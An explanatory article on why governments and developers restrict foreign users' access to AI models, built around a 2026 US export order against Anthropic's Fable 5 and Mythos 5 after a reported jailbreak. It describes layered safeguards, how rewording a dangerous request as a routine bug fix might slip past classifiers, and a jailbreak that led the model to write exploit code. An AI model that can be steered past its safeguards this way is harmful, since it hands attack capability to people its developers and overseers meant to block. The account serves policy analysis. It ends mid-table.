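# Security reasons for restricting foreign users' access to AI models

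## How access to an AI model is given, guarded and restricted

Governments and AI companies sometimes bar foreign users from an AI model on security grounds. These are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which write text and computer code on request and can work through long tasks with little supervision. Some of their skills can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software could help either the bank or a thief. Developers therefore fit their strongest models with safeguards to stop them from giving dangerous help, but people can sometimes get round these. One common argument for excluding foreign users is that, if safeguards can fail, dangerous abilities will reach hostile users abroad unless those users have no access to the model at all.

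On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department, apparently acting on this argument, began requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It lifted the requirement on 30 June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the requirement as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Companies had already been imposing narrower restrictions of their own.

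### Weights and remote access

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it learned in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture together are the entire working model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

Most people who use Claude or GPT have only remote access to the model. They type into an app, or their software sends a request through a programming interface (an API), and the model runs on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. The user receives only the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges the grades of access on a scale, from models that no outsider can reach to models whose developers publish the weights, training data and code. Between these are, in order, models available through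 an app, models available through an API, models that customers may fine-tune (train further on their own data) without receiving the weights, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone may download.

A developer's control over access depends mainly on whether users can download the model. Remote requests pass through machines that the developer controls or rents, so it can withdraw access by refusing them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, cut users off, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse, or retire the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and the copy's new owner can alter it, strip out its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling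 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore treats the release of weights as irreversible, and argues that this makes the checks before release far more important.

Open weights can be partly recalled, because sites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face, can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but it does little against determined ones, who can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Faults are also hard to repair. A company that runs a model for its users can correct a fault for all of them at once, but the publisher of open weights cannot make anyone install the corrected version. Safeguards built into the weights are fragile too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning"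 techniques, which aim to make a model resist harmful modification.

Open-weight models still have substantial benefits. People can run them privately, adapt them to languages that big companies neglect, and audit them independently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* opposes open release only for the most capable systems and keeps it for the lower tiers.

A government can restrict who uses a model like Fable 5 only because its developer kept the weights private, so theft of the weights would end that control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known, publicly confirmed cases of stolen weights as of December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

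### One request and its safeguards

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to find a vulnerability in a hospital's server software and write code that exploits it. Several separate safeguards apply to that request, some before the model produces any output.

The user needs an account, and Anthropic tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Smaller AI systems called classifiers then check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Fable 5's classifiers flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The hospital request falls under cybersecurity, so Fable 5 does not answer it. Depending on the settings, the user gets either a refusal or a reply from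 an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice of the switch. Anthropic also has a milder tool for its models, called response steering. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system adds to the instructions the model follows in that conversation.

Classifiers can block harmless requests and let dangerous ones through. Anthropic chose to err towards blocking, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It tunes the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one would have to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin mostly hinders people doing honest work in the flagged fields, such as the hospital's security staff. Other users seldom notice it. In early launch data reported by SecurityWeek,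 a trade publication, at least 95% of sessions ran without any hand-over to the weaker model.

The user might then reword the request as a routine bug fix and get it past the classifier. The model may still refuse, because Anthropic has trained it to decline dangerous tasks. If it starts to comply, classifiers also check the answer and can block it.

Monitoring is meant to catch users who split a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can reveal a pattern that no single exchange would show. For Fable 5, it also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study attacks afterwards. What they find can lead to a warning or a ban. Anthropic reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed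 42,000 bans, just over a tenth of those appealed. Accounts can be banned for any breach of the company's terms, including use from a country it does not serve, so the total does not measure the number of attackers.

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If, for example, each of three layers missed one dangerous request in ten, and the misses were independent, only one in a thousand would get past all three. The misses may not be independent, though, because wording that disguises a request well enough to pass a classifier may also get it past the model's trained refusals. In that case, more than one dangerous request in a thousand would get through.

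Many of these controls are part of the service around the model, and developers can vary them from one customer to the next. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should block. The disguised bug fix above would be one, if it worked. Most are narrow, in that they unlock a specific behaviour and nothing else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and developers fear it far more. (Someone who holds the weights hardly needs either, being free to retrain the model instead.)

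A newly released model draws many attempts to bypass its safeguards, partly because its abilities are valuable. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it expected adversaries "to be motivated to try to circumvent our safety measures", as quoted by SecurityWeek, and gave the example of people who could make money from cyberattacks. New safeguards also present a new challenge, and Bengio and colleagues found that attackers routinely devise new methods that work on new models. Wide safety margins probably increase the number of attempts, since a security engineer whose ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier has a reason to look for a way round it.

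AI developers invite many of the attempts to jailbreak their models. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the model's classifiers. When the model returned after the June order, the company opened a channel for researchers to submit jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. Reports that someone has jailbroken a new model are therefore almost certain eventually, and readers can tell little about the danger from them without knowing what the jailbreak unlocks.

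### The vocabulary of export control

The June order used export control law, under which a government requires a licence before certain goods, software or technology may leave the country or reach certain recipients. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for most commercial technology.

The statute printed in govinfo's *Export Control Reform* defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, gives refugees and people with asylum as examples of protected individuals. Foreign governments and companies not organised under US law are also foreign persons.

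A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would therefore count as Canadian. The rule developed around laboratories, and University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies it on the grounds that working in one is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Whether sending prompts to a model resembles working in a laboratory is legally disputed.

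### Five ways to restrict users

"Restricting foreign access" can mean at least five different rules, and companies or governments have used all of them.

The oldest and simplest restriction is by location. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and Anthropic's terms exclude a list of unsupported regions. Firms from those regions got around these limits through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic responded with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that the change went beyond the existing limits on location.

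Access can be restricted by nationality, limited to a named list, or denied to everyone. The June order went by nationality, covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that this included the company's own foreign employees. Two weeks later the Commerce Department moved partly to a named list. Its letter of 26 June dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Developers also keep such lists on their own initiative. In September Anthropic put the successor model Fable 5.1 on general sale but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

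Take a Canadian engineer who lives in Seattle on a work visa and writes software for a US-owned bank.

| The rule goes by | What the developer must know | Result for the engineer | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the request comes from | Keeps access | A work trip to an unsupported region |
| Nationality | Each user's citizenship and residence status | Loses access | A green card |
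| Ownership | Who owns the bank | Keeps access | Sale of most of the bank to a Chinese company |
| Named list | Whether the bank is on the list | Depends on the list | A change to the list |
| Ban on everyone | Nothing | Loses access | The end of the ban |

Under the nationality rule, a US citizen doing the same job at the same bank keeps access when the Canadian engineer loses it. A Chinese takeover of the bank would cut off both of them under the ownership rule. A list of approved organisations might also exempt the engineer from a nationality rule. The letter of 26 June covered deemed exports, so a bank in the annex could presumably have let its foreign staff use Mythos 5.

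The nationality rule is the hardest for everyone involved to follow. An internet connection gives a rough idea of where a user is, and company records show who owns a bank, but neither shows a user's nationality. The bank knows its employees' status, but even it might struggle to comply. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the June order could cover indirect use, through internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model. If the bank's code-checking software sends every change to Fable 5, an engineer who submits a change is using Fable 5 without logging in to it. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, including Americans.

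## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The outline of the case comes from five documents: three letters that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic on 12, 26 and 30 June 2026, and two statements that Anthropic published on 12 and 30 June. They establish what the government required and when, and on what terms it stopped, but contain little about why. Most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, and they told reporters different things.

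### Relations before the release

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's strongest models. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company had released the first Mythos model to 12 American technology and finance companies so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers did. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved, describes how the group then grew. About 40 more US software companies joined. Anthropic next gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Washington Post reporting that Fortune drew on, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration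 suspected of ties to China. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which denied that the suspicion had any basis.

The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this incident, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had withdrawn the telecommunications company's access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government wanted the controls before anyone at Amazon had tested the model.

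Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had wanted a contract letting it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

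On 2 June the president signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic welcomed the order but released Fable 5 before the scheme existed. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says this probably added to official frustration. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

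The US government knew about the launch in advance. Anthropic said on 12 June that in the weeks before the release it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic gave notice of the release several times and the government did not object. Within days Anthropic went further, telling Axios that it had received explicit approval. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, but this does not contradict either account of what the government knew.

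### Amazon's finding and its route to the White House

Anthropic released both versions of its new model on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some of the Glasswing partners. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said that their prompts had led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do the same, but Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced version.

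It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to examine the model. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, Nolan (2026) cites a Politico source familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an anonymous source who said the White House had approached Amazon to test Fable 5. The same post quotes a WIRED reporter's account that Amazon found the flaw through regular tests, which it runs because Fable operates on its software. Amazon's only public comment was that governments quite often "seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it does not share the details. This comment is consistent with a government request but does not confirm one.

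The accounts of how the finding reached the White House also differ. In Herrera and Nolan's version, it happened almost by accident. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the problem when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials on another subject on Thursday 11 June. He mentioned what his researchers had found, and the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy described the jailbreak to him the same day, but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

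The Financial Times, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Jassy spoke with officials on Friday. It understood that he had raised broad concerns about frontier models rather than anything specific to Anthropic. WIRED's reporter also dated the call to Friday but said it was about Fable 5's vulnerabilities, and added that Jassy had first tried to call Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not pick up. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night and shared a written report. There may have been several calls, which would explain some of the disagreement. The disagreement over what was discussed matters most, because a general worry about frontier models would hardly justify an order against one company.

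Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, and Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. Amazon would therefore probably lose money if Anthropic's best product were taken off the market, which makes it less likely that Jassy was trying to bring that about. But Amazon also had a reason to help officials, because its cloud business has many public-sector customers. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. After raising the issue, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations.

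Amazon was apparently not the only company involved, but reports differ on what the others did. Axios wrote that at least five more companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies, all testing the release, had found the workaround. The Fox claim is much stronger, because six separate discoveries would show that the weakness was easy to find. Six calls might all stem from a single report. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder, placed Jassy "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns and gave no number. Anthropic said on 12 June that, as far as it understood, someone had shared one potential jailbreak with the government. None of these reports names the other five companies, so readers cannot tell whether they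 were Anthropic's customers or its competitors.

### Friday 12 June

Both sides agree that, before sending the letter, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. They disagree about how long they talked, what the officials explained and how the company replied.

The government says it tried persuasion first. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday but could not persuade it to pull the model. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest account on the record in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" issued the export control. Senior officials told Politico that the export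 control was a last resort, and that Bessent had told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

A source at Anthropic gave Axios a different sequence of events, in which the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, said that Fable and Mythos posed a national security threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take them down. The source said the government offered no further details. According to Fox Business, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company ever refused to fix anything. Fox Business also reported an official's claim that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Anthropic's side replied that there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

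Much of this depends on what counts as a refusal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially held that the finding was "not a real issue". Company officials made a similar argument on the calls, saying that the bypass was simple, that other models could do as much and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Anthropic could have held that view and still been willing to repair the fault. It is much clearer that the company was unwilling to withdraw the model that afternoon, since the model was still running when the letter came.

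Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times republished its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick set out how to apply and warned of civil and criminal penalties. The letter took the form of an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that something it sells now needs a licence.

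According to Bloomberg, Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He did cite rules that let the government control civilian technology that a hostile country's military could use for intelligence. Reuters took this citation to be the reason and reported a concern about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Harvard Law Review noted that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The citation shows which legal power Lutnick was using, but it is weak evidence of what worried him. Anthropic had to infer from its conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the cause.

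Lutnick and Amodei spoke that evening. Amodei said, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to people familiar with the call who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes. If this account is accurate, Lutnick was using a rule about foreign persons to take the model away from everyone. The earlier demand to fix or withdraw Fable 5 supports this reading, because it did not distinguish between American and foreign users. According to Quartz (2026), the Journal also reported that Trump had personally authorised the restriction.

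By about 10 pm both models were offline for all customers, because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. Its other models kept running. In a statement that night, Anthropic said it was complying but considered the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, although Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis for the order. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It also accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

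Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to call the finding minor. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, at a valuation of $965 billion and with revenue running at $47 billion a year. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, gave Anthropic's view some outside support. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with its contents. But Anthropic had chosen her to read it, and the administration regarded her as a partisan Democrat.

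### From the shutdown to the exemption

A second explanation appeared over the weekend. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported in Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. His source was one person familiar with the matter, and he could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls with the company. Nolan, in Fortune, wrote that Semafor had reported that the group used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article mentions only access to Mythos. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the concern to a brief incident some weeks earlier, which was probably the one involving the South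 Korean telecommunications company.

Talks began at once, and on Saturday Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, represented the government, while Anthropic was represented by its co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck. The company then sent three senior technical staff to Washington: Dave Orr, its head of safeguards; Logan Graham, whose team assesses how dangerous its models are; and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts regard as impossible for any current model. On Thursday, however, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access, along with a joint framework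 for judging when a future jailbreak was dangerous.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, in a letter to Brown. He allowed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption explicitly covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use the model. He cited significant progress and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and releases, but did not explain what that meant. He also reserved the right to change the list of exempt institutions at any time, Axios reported.

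The restriction on Fable 5 remained, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards. This would make little sense if the strength of the safeguards were the only concern. Glasswing partners don't need to jailbreak Mythos 5 to use its hacking skills for defence, so Amazon's finding gave no obvious reason to take the model away from them in the first place. Lutnick's terms fit better with a concern about who held the model. He based the exemption on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a controlled product ends up with someone other than its approved recipient. Limiting access to a fixed list of known institutions reduces that risk, but it would not fix a weak safeguard on a product open to the public.

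### The terms of the lifting

More agencies had to approve the return of Fable 5. By 27 June, several had decided that it could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The same report credited Lutnick and Bessent with helping to calm the dispute. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique.

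On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown again and withdrew all controls on both models. He announced the decision on X the same day, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

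Anthropic's own list, published that day, was longer and more specific. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the company would give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards for testing before a broad release. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and give them its reports on attackers before publication. It would also set up dedicated teams for joint research, provide computing power for government testing, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so the order did not produce all of them. But early access is central to the complaint that Anthropic had treated the executive order too lightly.

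Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 18 days under control. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. Other partners, in the US and abroad, no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government before restoring their access.

### Kessler's testimony and the reasons for the order

The most senior official to answer Congress's questions about the decision was Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. He appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July to defend his budget. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. He did not mention Anthropic in the statement, but committee members brought the company up.

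Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked Kessler about the Wall Street Journal's report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order was based on an evaluation of how risky it would be to let the model spread and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, does this work, and that the government independently assesses frontier models.

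Kessler also confirmed that no review across government departments had taken place. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but he said that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), he told the committee that the restrictions rested on national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for all frontier models. Asked whether public rules for the whole industry would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen."

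His answer about the phone call is compatible with the press reports if Jassy's warning prompted the decision and a government assessment then justified it. But there was little time for a new assessment. On the earliest account, Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the letter reached Anthropic late on Friday afternoon. CAISI could have relied on earlier work, since the government had taken part in testing before the launch, and the NSA's reported concerns also went back further. But on 30 June Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very capable model. Even so, it casts some doubt on Kessler's suggestion that the case for the order came from CAISI.

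Other officials had attributed the order mainly to Anthropic's behaviour. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". Another thought an "attitude fix" might resolve the dispute. A White House official and Sacks denied that the earlier fight with the Pentagon had played any part. Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of using fear of AI to win regulation in its favour.

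The government's treatment of OpenAI, however, is evidence against an outright vendetta. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, Semafor reported. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Officials therefore seem to have applied a capability threshold to more than one developer. They did not need an export order against OpenAI, perhaps because it had accepted the review.

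Officials most likely wanted Fable 5 withdrawn because of the model's abilities and Amazon's report, and used export controls because Anthropic was reluctant to withdraw it. Kessler came close to describing the order as a warning to other developers. Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if a developer ignored the process in the executive order.

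Members of both parties wanted a firmer basis for such restrictions. On 18 June, while the models were still offline, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), had questioned Lutnick about the new use of export powers. At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. On 4 August, five Democratic senators were still asking what standards officials use to judge a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

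## The security reasons for excluding foreign users

Lutnick did not explain in his letter of 12 June why the government needed a rule against foreign users in particular. A law firm's note to clients, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), gives the reported starting point as the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. To get from there to a ban on foreign users, an official needs six premises:

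1. Without its safeguards, the model can help people do serious harm.
2. The people of concern, such as criminals and hostile intelligence services, can bypass those safeguards.
3. The bypass gives them a capability gain, meaning that they can do something with the model that other available tools would not allow.
4. Most of these people are foreign.
5. A rule against foreign persons would keep them out.
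6. The rule prevents more harm than it causes, and no narrower measure would do as well.

Premises 1 to 3 apply regardless of nationality. A jailbreak is a piece of text, and it works as well for a thief in Ohio as for a thief in Minsk. If officials know that the model is dangerous, that attackers can unlock it and that they would gain from doing so, they have a good reason to withdraw it from everyone until the developer repairs it, and no reason yet to exempt Americans. The case for barring only foreigners therefore depends heavily on premises 4 and 5, which concern who the attackers are and whether the rule would stop them.

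Premise 4 is much weaker than the claim that foreign users are mostly dangerous. If a model has a million foreign users, and 90 of its 100 attackers are foreign, then fewer than one in 10,000 foreign users is an attacker. The number of attackers can also be a misleading measure of the danger, because one competent intelligence service may do more damage than a thousand amateurs.

A little algebra shows how much the rule has to achieve. Officials can leave the model alone, bar foreign users, or withdraw it from everyone. Let H be the harm they expect if everyone keeps access, and s the share of that harm that barring foreigners would prevent. Let F be what foreign users lose without the model, and A what Americans lose. Barring foreigners is better than doing nothing if sH is greater than F. It is better than full withdrawal if the harm that remains, (1 − s)H, is less than A. Both conditions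 can hold for the same model only if

s > F / (F + A)

The rule has to remove a larger share of the harm (s) than of the benefit (F). Suppose foreign users get half of the model's benefit, 80% of the harm comes from foreign persons, and the rule stops half of that harm. Then s is 40%, which is below the required 50%, so barring foreigners is never the best option, however dangerous the model is. Officials should either leave the model available to everyone or withdraw it completely. If the rule stopped 80% of the foreign harm, s would be 64%, and the rule would be the best choice for moderately dangerous models. A government that cares little about foreigners' losses will put a lower value on F and find the rule easier to justify.

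### Acting before the facts are in

Officials rarely know these quantities within days of a launch. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 launched, and it takes time to find out what a reported jailbreak lets users do and whether older models could do it too. A defender of the June order can argue that this uncertainty is itself a reason to act.

The argument is that leaving a dangerous model unrestricted is a worse mistake than restricting a harmless one. Users of a harmless model would lose some weeks of access, and officials could then lift the restriction. But attackers may spend those weeks using a dangerous model to break into hospitals and banks, and nobody can recall the stolen data. Even a modest chance of serious damage can therefore justify a pause. For example, if officials think there is a 10% chance that premises 1 to 3 are true, and the damage would then be 50 times the harm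 caused by the pause, the expected damage is five times that harm.

AI developers sometimes reason this way too. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that controlled tests give only ambiguous evidence of dangerous biological uses, but that it had introduced strong safeguards anyway "out of an abundance of caution". Mayer Brown comes close to defending the June order in the same way, writing that the government saw a significant threat, used the tools it had, and remained free to write more tailored controls later. The partial exemption two weeks later fits this reading.

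The precautionary argument is strongest for a short pause after a specific, credible warning. Without such a warning, it would apply to every new model, since each probably has jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. The argument also weakens as test results come in, because officials can no longer say they don't know how serious the risk is.

Precaution is a much weaker reason for excluding only foreign users than for pausing a model for everyone. Officials who are unsure whether a model is dangerous have a reason to pause it, and if they are also unsure whether the attackers are foreign, that reason applies to American users too.

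The best reply is that export law gave Lutnick a quick way to force the model offline. But this worked only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that checked passports could have kept Fable 5 running for every American without fixing the jailbreak.

### Reasons that do not need a jailbreak

Foreign military intelligence services may not need to bypass a model's safeguards, because much of their work is translating, sorting and summarising, which a model will do for almost anyone. Anthropic described one user, probably affiliated with China's army, who loaded footage of one tracked person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The user believed the model was Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but according to Anthropic, Moonshot had passed the request to Claude without telling the user.

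Premise 4 is true by definition for foreign armies, but this reason supports restricting users from only a few countries. Harvard Law Review found it odd that Lutnick cited a regulation about a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, in an order that covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". A wider rule might make sense if the listed countries' services regularly buy access through companies elsewhere.

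Theft of a model's weights is a separate danger that requires no jailbreak. The main threat comes from staff, contractors and hackers who break into the developer's network, so barring ordinary users abroad from Fable 5 would not protect its weights. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A rule about which employees may handle the weights could prevent some such thefts, and the June order did cover Anthropic's foreign staff.

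Distillation works through ordinary user access, because a rival laboratory needs only the model's answers. The table shows which of the six premises each reason depends on.

| Reason | 1: Serious harm | 2: Bypass | 3: Capability gain | 4: Mostly foreign | 5: Rule keeps them out | 6: Worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military intelligence | Yes | No | Yes | True by definition | Yes | Yes |
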